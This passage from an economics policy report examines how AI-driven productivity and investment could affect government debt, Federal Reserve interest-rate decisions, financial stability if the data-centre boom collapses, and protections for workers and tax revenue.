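Payments would also depend on a statistic that the borrowing government itself produces and often revises. Argentina issued securities of this kind when it restructured its debt in 2005. It later changed how it calculated GDP and made no payment for 2013, and in 2023 a court in London ordered it to pay investors about €1.3 billion. A country with a trusted statistics office could avoid a dispute like that but would still need rules for revisions. Issuing a modest amount would be a sensible way to find out what investors charge, but there is no good case yet for financing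 most of the debt this way.

### Spending the money after it arrives

The cheapest protection is to base the budget on cautious growth forecasts and spend additional revenue only once the government has it. The cost is that some spending has to wait. Suppose a government will accept debt of 161 percent of GDP in 30 years, hopes for growth of 2.3 percent, and pays 1.8 percent interest. By the debt equation, if it trusts the growth forecast, it can raise its primary deficit from 2 to 2.64 percent of GDP at once. But with that larger deficit, debt will reach 180 percent of GDP if growth turns out to be 1.8 percent, and 202 percent if growth is 1.3 percent.

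Suppose the government keeps the deficit at 2 percent for ten years while it finds out whether the fast growth is real. If it is, the government can run a primary deficit of about 2.9 percent for the remaining 20 years and still end with debt at 161 percent, so it has only postponed the spending. But people who needed help during the first ten years will have gone without it, so waiting suits permanent tax cuts and general spending increases better than emergency support. It is also a poor fit for investments that would themselves raise growth.

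The rule needs to define when the money has arrived. Tax receipts are a better test than productivity figures, which statisticians may revise for years. Average receipts over several years would be a safer measure than receipts from a single good year, particularly when much of the revenue comes from rising share prices.

Canada did something similar from the mid-1990s. Its finance ministry deliberately budgeted on more pessimistic assumptions than private forecasters used, and set aside a reserve, usually C$3 billion, that went towards paying off debt if nothing went wrong. The federal government moved from large deficits to a surplus in 1997–98 and stayed in surplus for about a decade. Cautious budgeting was partly responsible, but so were a strong American economy and deep spending cuts. Surpluses kept exceeding forecasts, which led critics to accuse ministers of hiding money, and the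 government often spent the excess at the end of the year with little debate in parliament. A law setting out in advance how much of a windfall would go to debt, and how much to taxes and spending, would have dealt with most of these complaints.

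## Should central banks cut interest rates on the promise of higher productivity?

Central banks should wait until higher productivity is bringing inflation down. If they cut rates earlier, they risk further raising spending that people and firms have already increased because they expect a boom. The risk is greater than usual in the United States because inflation is too high. Reuters' *Fed rate hike seen next week, with two on tap in 2027* (2026) puts it at 3.8 percent in October, against the Federal Reserve's target of 2 percent. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 3.3 percent.

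### Two opposite effects

Higher productivity lowers costs. If a worker who earns $30 an hour makes 10 lamps an hour, each lamp costs $3 in wages. If the same worker makes 12, the wage cost per lamp falls to $2.50, and the firm can charge less without losing money. When this happens across the economy, inflation falls and the central bank has room to cut its interest rate.

Expected productivity growth raises both prices and r*, the natural rate of interest. People who think they will be richer spend more today, and firms invest to be ready for the boom, but the economy cannot yet produce the extra goods.

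Musalem explains that which effect is stronger depends partly on how long the improvement lasts. After a one-off improvement, people expect little further growth, so they do not spend much more and the lower costs matter most. If they expect productivity to grow quickly for years, their spending rises more and for longer, and can outweigh the lower costs.

Central bankers often start from a formula that the Stanford economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

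**interest rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap**

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its potential, so it is negative in a slump. Under the Taylor rule, the central bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 percentage points when inflation rises by 1 point, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation.

Suppose r* is 1 percent and output is at its potential. With core inflation at 3.3 percent, the rule gives 1 + 3.3 + 0.65 = 4.95 percent, about a point above the Fed's actual range of 3.75 to 4 percent in early December 2026. Now suppose AI has raised potential output by 2 percent more than officials think. The output gap is then minus 2 percent, the rule gives 3.95 percent, and the Fed's rate is about right. But if people expect fast growth to last, and this has raised r* by a point, the rule gives 4.95 percent again.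 An official who counted the extra capacity but not the rise in r* would set the rate too low.

### A surprise boom and an expected one

Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argued in May 2026 that the right response to a productivity boom depends on whether people expect it. In September the Chicago Fed published the simulations behind his argument. They use a simple New Keynesian model, in which wages and prices adjust slowly, so the central bank can affect output by changing interest rates. The bank follows a Taylor rule and updates it whenever r* changes. In both simulations, TFP grows 1 percentage point a year faster than normal for ten years.

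| | People are surprised throughout | People foresee the whole boom |
|---|---|---|
| r* | No change | Rises |
| Inflation | Falls | Falls about as much |
| Output gap | Rises | Rises about as much |
| Central bank's interest rate | Falls about 0.75 points | Rises about 0.5 points |

In the surprise boom, people always expect growth to return to normal in the next period, so they never spend in advance. Wages lag behind productivity and production gets cheaper. Inflation falls far enough for the central bank to cut its rate, even though output is above its potential.

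When people foresee a productivity boom, they try to spend some of their future income now. The central bank has to raise interest rates to encourage saving and keep spending in line with what firms can produce. Inflation still falls, because firms take the lower costs they expect into account when they set prices. The central bank would therefore be raising rates while inflation was below target, which would be hard to explain to the public.

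Inflation and the output gap behave about the same in both cases, so the rise in r* must account for nearly all of the 1.25-point difference in interest rates. An actual boom would probably be partly expected and partly a surprise. The effects of separate shocks roughly add up in a model like this, so if people foresaw 60 percent of the extra growth, the two responses would cancel out and the central bank would leave its rate unchanged. It would cut only if they foresaw less.

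The Chicago Fed also simulated a central bank that leaves r* unchanged in its rule and waits for inflation to appear. In a fully foreseen boom, inflation rises above target and stays there for about five years, and the economy overheats much more. The central bank eventually has to raise its rate further than if it had followed r* from the start.

### Do people spend money they only expect to have?

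Christopher Waller, a Fed governor who appeared on a panel with Goolsbee in May, doubted that people spend much in advance, because households are slow to change their habits, and many live from pay cheque to pay cheque and cannot borrow against future income. In their model, the Chicago economists gave households a realistic degree of habit, then made about a third of them spend all their income as they received it, and then combined the two. The direction of the results did not change, even when 99 percent of households lived from pay cheque to pay cheque.

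When 99 percent of households cannot choose between saving and spending, the remaining 1 percent set r* for the whole economy, so the 99 percent result is less reassuring than it sounds. The foreseen boom also assumes that those households know exactly how fast productivity will grow for ten years. Neither of the features Waller suggested changes that assumption, which is probably the model's least realistic.

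Real households do not seem to plan like this. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), two economists at the Minneapolis Fed doubt that many people connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. But some people are already spending their stock market gains from AI. By late July 2026, the S&P 500 index of American share prices had risen 80 percent since the release of ChatGPT. Alisdair McKay, one of the two, estimates that people spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar of share wealth. On that estimate, the gains add between 0.5 and 1 percent of GDP to consumer spending each year.

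Investment has added less to demand than one might expect from the sums spent on data centres. Total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing's share has fallen while technology's has risen. High interest rates are one reason housing investment is weak, so a rate cut could revive it and put more pressure on prices. McKay thinks AI has so far raised demand more than it has raised the economy's capacity.

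Long-term bond yields, however, have fallen around AI releases. PIMCO, an investment company, concludes from this that investors have lowered their estimates of r*, though the fall has other possible explanations. Goolsbee is probably right that expectations about AI are raising demand, but the evidence suggests that they affect r* less than they would in the fully foreseen boom he describes.

### If the gains come late or never

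In the Chicago simulations, productivity growth actually speeds up. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) considers what happens when people expect a boom that may not come. It uses a larger model of the American economy, with investment and taxes, to study a news shock, a change in spending today caused by new expectations about future productivity. Households and firms learn that productivity will be much higher in a year. They start spending more, inflation rises, and the Fed raises its rate.

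If productivity rises on schedule, the economy can produce more, inflation falls back towards 2 percent, and the Fed can cut. In another simulation, the Fed keeps its rate constant. Output and inflation jump more at the start, and inflation stays above target even after the gains arrive. Higher productivity raises r*, so an unchanged interest rate stimulates the economy more and more.

If productivity does not rise after a year, people realise they will be poorer than they thought, and output and investment growth fall abruptly. Inflation stays high because the earlier spending pushed up prices and capacity did not grow as expected. The Fed has to keep its rate above normal even though growth is weak.

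The model assumes a one-year delay, but firms may take much longer to get large gains from AI, which could prolong the period of extra demand. The model also assumes that interest rates don't affect productivity. The St. Louis Fed acknowledges that cheap credit might help firms adopt AI sooner, and some people see this as a reason to cut rates.

Musalem finds that argument weak because it holds only if AI delivers the productivity gains and interest rates substantially affect investment in AI. He adds that a cut could reduce investment if it made investors doubt that inflation would return to target, because they would then demand higher long-term interest rates.

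### If AI replaces workers

AI could also reduce demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study an economy in which workers spend everything they earn while the owners of capital save part of their income. When firms replace workers with AI, income moves from workers to owners, who spend less of it.

Their numerical example shows how this can cause a slump. Suppose output is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. Workers spend their 60, and owners consume and invest their 40. Automation then raises the owners' share of income from 40 to 43 percent. If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate constant, the owners in this model still consume and invest 40 in total. Output has to fall to 93, so that 40 is 43 percent of it. With full employment, output would eventually have risen to 110.

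The central bank can prevent the slump by keeping demand high enough for full employment, but this may cause inflation at first. Automation reduces the need for workers, so firms will employ everyone only if wages fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, so most of the adjustment has to come from higher prices. A central bank that allowed no extra inflation would cause unemployment instead.

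Over time, the same shift in income lowers r*, because workers have less to spend. If r* falls too far, the central bank may be unable to cut its rate enough to restore full employment. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. Either would hold down prices by making workers cheaper to hire, and would give workers more to spend.

This is the best theoretical argument for lower rates, but it mostly applies later. In Fornaro and Wolf's main example, r* rises at first because firms invest heavily in automation, and falls only when that investment slows. The United States shows few signs of such a slump. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and Horwich reports that households are saving an unusually small share of their income. But workers' share of business output is at a record low, so a central bank should watch for weak consumer spending as AI spreads.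 Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, and they note that AI could raise demand if it speeds up scientific discovery.

### The debate at the Federal Reserve

Kevin Warsh made the case for lower rates before he became chairman of the Fed in 2026. In a newspaper article in late 2025, he called AI a "significant disinflationary force", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). He argued that if firms can produce more with the same workers and machines, the economy can grow faster without pushing up prices.

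Dudley (2026), in *AI Is No Excuse for the Fed to Cut Interest Rates*, attributes a bolder version of the argument to Warsh and to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. They argue that the Fed should cut before the gains appear, because its forecasting models rely on data from before AI. Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, disagrees. Bessent and Warsh may be right that the models would miss a new era, but a new era could also mean a higher r*, so doubts about the models do not show that rates should be lower.

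Warsh was more cautious in a speech on 16 November 2026. He referred to AI as "SI", for "super intelligence". Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, explains that an executive order by President Trump requires federal agencies to use the term. Warsh presented three scenarios that Fed staff had begun to study:

- **Shared gains:** Growth stays above its long-run average, workers and owners of capital both benefit, and the country remains close to full employment.
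- **Job losses:** Growth is still above average, but automation pushes unemployment above the level consistent with full employment, as Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) reports.
- **Disappointment:** Investment in AI earns less than expected, share prices fall, and the economy slows.

In *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, Pringle (2026) reports that Warsh called these scenarios illustrations, not forecasts, and said the most accurate scenario might be one his staff had not drawn up. Rugaber notes that Warsh did not discuss AI's effect on inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centre construction for rising prices. A fourth scenario, in which people spend productivity gains before they arrive, would have covered those colleagues' main worry.

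Warsh also said that AI could make new ideas arrive faster and keep growth well above its long-run average. If he is right, rates may need to be higher. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, had said three days earlier that permanently faster productivity growth could push up interest rates even if inflation fell.

Goolsbee is more worried about the next few years. "The bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise," he said (Kitco, 2026). Later in May he said a supply shock, such as higher oil prices, would make the problem worse (Reuters).

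Musalem agrees that AI could eventually lower inflation, but his staff put the chance that fast productivity growth has returned at 25 percent, and he wants stronger evidence than that. If the Fed cuts now and the gains do not arrive, it will have worsened existing inflation, whereas if it restrains demand now and they do arrive, it can cut later. Delaying a cut can also hurt people, since some may lose their jobs or be unable to afford a mortgage. But a central bank can correct a rate that is too high within months, while bringing down inflation that people have come to expect can take years.

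There is little evidence that AI is already lowering inflation overall. Horwich cites European research that found lower inflation in industries where more firms had adopted AI. But American software prices, which used to fall, have been flat or rising since generative AI appeared, even though people use it most for programming. Part of that rise comes from computer storage, which the official software index includes and data centres have made more expensive. In a survey of 45 academic economists reported by GlobeSt (2026), 58 percent thought AI's likely effect on inflation would be 0.2 percent or less.

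Labour costs fit Warsh's argument better. Reuters reports that average hourly pay rose 3 percent in the year to November. Output per hour rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter, so labour costs per unit of output were rising only about 0.6 percent a year. Wages are therefore unlikely to be keeping inflation high. Fuel prices explain part of it, as does data centres' demand for chips, electricity and copper. A rate cut would not increase the supply of fuel and could increase demand from data centres.

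The Fed has moved in the opposite direction from what Warsh originally proposed. By August it had left rates unchanged at all five of its meetings that year, according to Fox Business' *Warsh says Fed's main focus should be on prices*. In September it voted unanimously to raise them by a quarter of a point, its first increase in three years, as Mueller (2026) reported in *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*. In October it kept rates at 3.75 to 4 percent, although officials Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack wanted another increase, according to Irwin (2026) in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*.

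In early December, traders expected interest rates to rise to between 4 and 4.25 percent at the meeting on 8 and 9 December. After learning that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, they still expected that rise, but expected only two further increases in 2027 instead of three.

### The 1970s and the 1990s

The 1970s show what can happen when a central bank overestimates productivity. In a series of papers in the early 2000s, Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Fed, reconstructed the figures officials used at the time. For most of the decade, officials thought the economy was producing far less than it could, but later estimates put potential output much lower. Orphanides found that a Taylor rule using the original figures would have set interest rates close to the ones the Fed actually chose, so following the rule would not have prevented the inflation.

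Growth in output per hour fell from 2.7 percent a year before 1973 to 1.5 percent afterwards. If officials took four years to notice, they would overestimate potential output by about 5 percent, and the Taylor rule would set the interest rate about 2.5 points too low. If they never corrected the error, inflation would keep rising until the rule's response to above-target inflation offset the 2.5 points, at about 5 points above target. With a target of 2 percent, inflation would settle at about 7 percent, close to the American average for the 1970s.

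The Fed's weak response to inflation was a cause too, along with bad estimates. The economists Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler found that before 1979 the Fed typically raised its rate by less than the rise in expected inflation, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms as inflation got worse. Musalem adds that officials blamed inflation on oil prices and other causes outside their control. That explanation is tempting again in 2026 because oil prices are part of the problem.

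People who want lower rates like to cite the 1990s. In the middle of that decade, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan noticed that inflation was falling even as profits and wages rose and unemployment fell. He correctly concluded that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed. Other officials wanted to raise rates to prevent inflation, but Greenspan persuaded them to wait, apart from a quarter-point rise in March 1997.

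But Greenspan did not cut rates to accommodate higher productivity. Musalem points out that the Fed kept its rate above 5 percent while core inflation fell from about 3 percent towards 2, which left the rate at more than 3 percent after inflation. In early December 2026, the Fed's rate was about 0.6 percent after core inflation. The Fed did cut rates in 1998, because of a financial crisis that had spread from Asia to Russia and Brazil and brought down a large American hedge fund. Within a year, once the economy had begun to overheat, it started raising rates again, and it did so six times in 1999 and 2000.

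Unlike Warsh, Greenspan also had help from improving government budgets, expanding trade, and a recession in Asia that lowered the price of raw materials. Goolsbee compares the mid-1990s to a boom that comes as a surprise, and the late 1990s to one that people expect. With share prices high and companies spending heavily on a boom they expect, 2026 looks more like 1999 than 1996. Greenspan's success mainly shows that a central bank can hold off raising rates when inflation is already falling, so it is not a precedent for cutting them when inflation is well above target.

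### Setting rates without knowing r*

A central bank can avoid some of these errors by using a rule that does not depend on r* or potential output. Orphanides and John Williams, now the president of the New York Fed, proposed this approach in a 2002 paper for the Brookings Institution. The central bank starts from its current interest rate and adjusts it in response to inflation and to the change in unemployment. One version, which the Fed has published in its reports to Congress, is:

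**new interest rate = last quarter's rate + 0.5 × (inflation − target) − change in unemployment over the past year**

If core inflation is 3.3 percent and unemployment has not changed over the year, the central bank raises its rate by 0.65 percentage points. If unemployment has instead risen by 0.65 points, it leaves the rate alone. If inflation falls to 1.5 percent with unemployment steady, it cuts the rate by 0.25 points.

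The advantage of the Orphanides–Williams rule is that the central bank does not have to know where its interest rate will end up. Suppose r* has risen from 1 to 2 percent and nobody has noticed. A central bank that keeps using 1 percent in the Taylor rule will set its rate too low until inflation reaches 4 percent, when the rule's extra response to inflation offsets the error. A central bank that uses the Orphanides–Williams rule will keep raising its rate as long as inflation is above 2 percent and unemployment is steady. In a surprise productivity boom, falling inflation would lead it to cut its rate without first having to decide whether AI was the cause.

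Some versions use output growth instead of the change in unemployment. They are less suitable here because the central bank has to compare actual growth with the growth of potential output, which is in dispute. Unemployment figures avoid that problem but can also mislead. According to Reuters, the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November because the labour force shrank, not because more people found work.

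Orphanides and Williams also found that underestimating how large the errors in the estimates might be does more harm than overestimating it. Brainard's related advice is to make less use of a tool whose effect is uncertain. Here the central bank instead gives less weight to an uncertain measurement, and it can still respond fully to inflation, which it can measure fairly well.

The rule has drawbacks. It responds to inflation only after it appears, so it would not prevent the early overheating in Goolsbee's expected boom. It can also push interest rates too high, because the central bank keeps raising them while inflation is above target, even if inflation is already falling quickly. And if AI changes how firms set prices, rules that worked well on past data may work less well in future. *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy* (Lenzu, 2026) argues that AI could change how inflation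 responds to shocks even when the usual measures of spare capacity stay the same.

Large-scale job losses would be the hardest case for the rule. If AI replaced many workers, unemployment would rise and the central bank would cut its rate, as it would in an ordinary recession. The cut would help if the main problem were weak spending. But if the people who lost their jobs lacked the skills employers wanted, lower rates would raise prices without getting many of them back to work.

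## What if the AI investment boom ends before the productivity gains arrive?

The United States could well fall into recession, but it would probably still get much of the productivity gain. After technology shares crashed in 2000, business investment fell for two years while output per hour kept growing fast. The damage from a crash depends on who lent money to finance the boom and whether governments have already spent the tax revenue it brought in.

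A crash would not mean that technology had stagnated, because an invention can work well and still lose money for its investors. Wachter and Wachter put the capital spending of five large American technology firms at $155 billion in 2022 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10 percent a year, one year's purchases at the 2026 level have to earn about $200 billion a year after running costs. If the firms spent that much every year for five years, the required earnings would reach about $1 trillion a year. The real requirement is lower, since some of the money pays for buildings that last longer. But even if AI is worth that much to its users, AI companies may not earn it if competition drives prices down. The profits could also come several years after the loans are due.

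### The size of the boom and who is paying for it

The forecast of $755 billion is about 2.4 percent of American GDP. The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who calculates that data centre construction is less than half the size of the housing boom that ended in the 2008 crisis. That boom peaked at 6.6 percent of GDP.

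Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes about 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 2 percent growth over three recent quarters to AI investment. That figure does not subtract imports. If an American firm buys $1 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion and GDP does not change. The economist Menzie Chinn finds in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as investment in computers and software added. The boom therefore raises American output by much less than the total spent, and mostly through construction and software.

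The AI boom has also displaced other investment. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, while housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent. Baker (2026) writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that builders in many places cannot find workers.

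Anyone whose pension fund tracks the American stock market has a stake in the boom. At the end of 2025, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value.

Until 2026 the largest firms could pay for most of their data centres out of profits, but now they borrow heavily. The Federal Reserve examined this borrowing for the first time in its November 2026 report on financial stability. The table gives the main figures, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The last three rows cover Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

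| Type of financing | Amount |
|---|---|
| New debt for advanced computing, 2026 to October | more than $680 billion |
| All publicly issued debt for advanced computing | more than $1.1 trillion |
| Debt on the seven firms' balance sheets | about $800 billion |
| Leases they have signed that have not yet started | more than $1 trillion |
| Their guarantees and purchase commitments | more than $2 trillion |

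These amounts overlap, so they cannot be summed. The leases and commitments are not equivalent to debt, because they include payments due many years from now and guarantees that may never cost anything. The table leaves out most private credit (loans from investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system) because nobody has complete figures for it.

The guarantees are likely to cost chipmakers the most when their sales are falling. Suppose a small computing company borrows $1 billion to buy chips, and the chipmaker promises the lender that the chips will still be worth $400 million in three years. If demand for AI collapses and the chips fetch only $100 million, the chipmaker owes the lender $300 million.

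John Williams of the New York Fed told Reuters in August that he did not see a bubble and was not very worried about the borrowing, because the companies managing it have high earnings. That argument is good for Microsoft or Alphabet but weaker for the data-centre developers that borrow against those firms' leases, and for the lenders that hold the riskiest part of the developers' debt.

### From share prices to spending, lenders and taxes

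Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a stock market crash on the scale of the one in 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion. Alisdair McKay estimates that households spend 3 cents more a year for each dollar they gain in share wealth. If they cut spending at the same rate when they lose wealth, a $20 trillion loss would reduce their spending by about $600 billion a year, or 1.9 percent of GDP.

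Rich people would make most of the spending cuts, since the wealthiest 10 percent of households own almost 90 percent of shares and share funds, as Horwich reports. But the restaurants and builders they stopped paying would lay off workers who own no shares. American consumer spending also has little besides share gains to support it. Baker points out that total wages rose only 0.6 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, while consumer spending was growing at an annual rate of 3.8 percent. He thinks share gains explain most of the gap.

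If the five firms halved their 2026 spending, investment would also fall by about $380 billion, or 1.2 percent of GDP. If half of that money would have gone to imports, the direct loss to American output would be 0.6 percent. Together with the fall in consumer spending, the loss would be about 2.5 percent of GDP, roughly a year's normal growth, before counting the effects of layoffs and failed lenders. However, households would take more than a year to fully adjust their spending, and homebuilding could offset some of the loss as interest rates fell and construction workers became easier to find.

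Lenders would lose money when developers lost their tenants. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (which lend to smaller firms) hold much of the riskier debt. Business development companies are already limiting how much investors can withdraw, according to *美联储重磅报告* (Fan, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, developers, private lenders and power companies. Most of these borrowers would survive a crash, so the banks would lose only a small part of that sum. Fed governor Michael Barr worries more that nobody knows where the losses would fall, because investors who cannot tell sound lenders from weak ones may pull their money out of both.

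Tax revenue would fall faster than GDP. According to US Treasury figures, federal tax on capital gains, the profits from selling shares and other assets, fell from $127 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002, a loss of about 0.7 percent of GDP. Over roughly the same period, a federal surplus of more than 2 percent of GDP turned into a deficit of more than 3 percent, though tax cuts, the recession and military spending also contributed.

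The American government has less room to respond than it did in 2001. That year the Fed cut its interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent, and public debt was about a third of GDP. In late 2026 the rate is already below 4 percent, inflation is well above target, and debt is about as large as GDP. Inflation could also stay high after growth stops, as in the St. Louis Fed's simulation of a boom that never comes. *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy* describes how costs could rise while the financial system is fragile if AI is slow to pay off, and argues that interest rates alone are a poor tool for dealing with both problems. A rate cut would help borrowers but make inflation worse.

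### Railways in the 1840s and technology shares in 2000

British railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Railway building did not peak until 1847, when it took up around 7 percent of national income. Building continued after share prices fell because shareholders had paid only a deposit, and companies could demand the rest to fund lines they had already begun. Many families had to sell other assets to pay, which added to a financial crisis in 1847. By the early 1850s, annual investment was less than a third of its peak.

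Britain's railway network grew from about 2,000 miles at the end of 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and the lines remained after the investment boom ended. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in a 2004 paper that steam power, including railways and steamships, added 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1830 and 1850, and 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. The larger gains therefore came after most of the original shareholders had taken their losses.

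In the United States, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Business investment began to fall in early 2001 and did not recover until 2003. Yet output per hour grew about 4 percent in both 2002 and 2003, faster than in most of the boom years, and its growth did not slow until around 2005. Firms already owned the computers and were still learning how to use them, so the gains came late, as the productivity J-curve describes. Part of the gain also came from firms cutting staff to restore profits. Unemployment rose from about 4 percent in 2000 to 6.3 percent in June 2003.

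AI firms started out financially stronger than the telecoms companies of the 1990s, many of which borrowed heavily and went bankrupt. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports the Fed's view that the biggest data-centre owners needed little debt until 2026 because they had large cash flows. But Fan says the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the telecoms boom.

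AI equipment also wears out sooner. A railway cutting or a fibre-optic cable can last for decades, while AI chips may be worth replacing after about five years. If the chips in use were evenly spread in age from new to five years old and firms stopped buying more, only 40 percent would be left after three years. Some of what the boom paid for would last longer, including buildings, power lines and the AI models, which firms can copy for almost nothing. Because AI is quickly getting cheaper to run, the remaining chips could also do much more than they do today. A crash would probably delay new, more capable models more than it would reduce the use of existing ones.

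### How high share prices can help to justify themselves

High share prices may make the economy permanently richer even if they are wrong when investors pay them. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which this can happen, though the argument depends on three assumptions.

1. Firms invest more when the stock market values their equipment at more than it costs to build.
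2. AI equipment does the work of people. Ordinary machines earn less as they multiply, because there are too few workers to use them. AI equipment supplies its own labour, so returns hold up until AI runs out of tasks, data or electricity.
3. The owners of capital save a larger share of their income as they get richer, so they become willing to accept a lower return.

The return they require in the long run is:

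**required return = impatience ÷ (1 + strength of the saving motive × owners' wealth)**

Suppose impatience is 8 percent, the saving motive is 0.01, and AI equipment earns 5 percent a year after wear and tear. These numbers are invented, but the table follows from Caballero's formulas.

| Capital already installed | Return owners require, percent | How much investors must overestimate returns, points |
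|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 2 |
| 40 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 80 | 4.4 | 0 |

An economy that starts with 20 units of capital will continue to have little AI if investors judge AI's returns correctly, because they want 6.7 percent and AI returns only 5 percent. If they overestimate the return by more than 2 percentage points, share prices rise and firms build. Share prices then fall as investors gradually learn the true return. The economy keeps adding equipment after prices fall only if firms have already installed more than 60 units. With 80 units, for example, owners are rich enough to accept 4.4 percent, so the equipment is worth keeping. With only 40, they want 5.7 percent, so firms let the equipment wear out and the economy returns to where it began.

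Workers earn higher wages but a smaller share of total income if the economy crosses the threshold. The investors who paid for the boom take the losses when prices fall. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Caballero also found that a loss of confidence could cause a crash by itself, since lower share prices stop the investment that would have justified higher prices.

The model explains why asking whether AI is a bubble may not have a yes-or-no answer, but it is much less useful for deciding when a boom has gone on long enough. Caballero did not fit it to data, so nobody can tell which row of the table describes the United States. The model also leaves out bank failures and unemployment, the main reasons to fear a crash.

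### Protections that cost little if the boom lasts

Bank stress tests are the easiest place to start. The Fed already checks every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and the test covers their AI exposures. In the 2025 test, share prices halved, unemployment reached 10 percent, and 22 banks absorbed about $550 billion of losses without running short of capital. But interest rates also fell in that scenario, which raised the value of the bonds banks own. An AI scenario should combine defaults by developers, private lenders and power companies with long-term interest rates that stay high. Fan reports that banks still have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, so this combination could hurt them more than a standard recession. Fed staff are already studying what would happen if AI disappoints, and turning that work into a bank test would cost very little.

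Stress tests do not reach most private lenders, so regulators also need better information about them. For each loan, a fund could report the borrower, the technology firm renting the building, and any guarantor of the debt. Ten lenders may each make a modest loan to a different developer without knowing that all ten developers depend on the same tenant. A regulator with all ten reports would see the concentration. Lenders would object to revealing their terms to competitors, but they could report confidentially and the regulator could publish only totals.

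Governments can also avoid treating capital-gains revenue as permanent. A measure that California's voters approved in 2014 requires the state to put capital-gains tax revenue above 8 percent of its general tax revenue towards reserves and debt. If the state collected $200 billion in taxes, including $26 billion from capital gains, $10 billion would go towards reserves and debt. The rule did not prevent large deficits after share prices fell in 2022, because the state had committed much of its remaining windfall. A lower threshold would protect the budget better, but it would also postpone some spending. CBO already assumes that capital gains will return to their usual share of GDP, so at the federal level the main danger is that Congress will spend the money anyway.

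The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes going further, for example by requiring pension funds to sell securities that depend on data centres. This would protect pensioners from a later crash, but many funds selling at once could push down prices and cause the losses the rule was meant to prevent. Limiting new purchases would be safer.

The main objection to any restraint is that it could stop useful investment. Caballero's model gives this some support, since in the model a boom that ends too early leaves nothing behind. The objection is a good reason not to try to bring share prices down, but it is weak against stress tests, disclosure and cautious budgeting, which leave firms free to build with their own money. If better information made lenders charge risky developers more, some projects would not go ahead, but their workers and electricity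 could go to housing or factories instead. Bank losses can do wider damage than shareholder losses, because banks that fail stop lending to firms that have nothing to do with AI. Higher capital requirements for bank loans to data-centre developers would therefore be justified if an AI stress test found large losses.

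## Which protections for workers and tax revenue make sense before the outcome is known?

The cheapest way to prepare for job losses from AI is to set up programmes that pay out only when people lose their jobs. Better unemployment insurance and a small wage insurance scheme would be useful even if AI changed little. A universal basic income would not be useful in that case, because it would cost about as much as in a transformed economy. To protect its revenue, the United States could introduce a low national consumption tax and raise it later if income moves from wages to capital.

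### When growth helps the budget but not most workers

In the first of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, everyone's income rises by the same percentage, and debt in 2056 is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than projected. In the other three, all the additional income goes to the top fifth of the distribution.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth, points a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the additional income | Change in debt after 30 years, points of GDP |
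|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal gains | 0.5 | None | Top fifth | −49 |
| Job losses | 0.5 | 2 percent | Top fifth | −49 |
| Capital takes all | 1.0 | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the top fifth | −49 |

Unequal gains reduce debt more than shared ones because the top fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. Dynan and colleagues did not estimate the job-loss scenario separately. They assume that those who keep their jobs make up the lost output, and they leave out the extra benefits that people without work would claim, so the actual reduction in debt would be smaller.

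When all the gains go to capital, growth speeds up by twice as much but debt falls no further, because the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume tax rates of 10 percent on ordinary new investments and 28 percent on existing assets and unusually high profits. The average is 19 percent, which they cut to 15 percent to allow for evasion. If the top fifth received the gains as both wages and capital income, debt would fall by 94 points.

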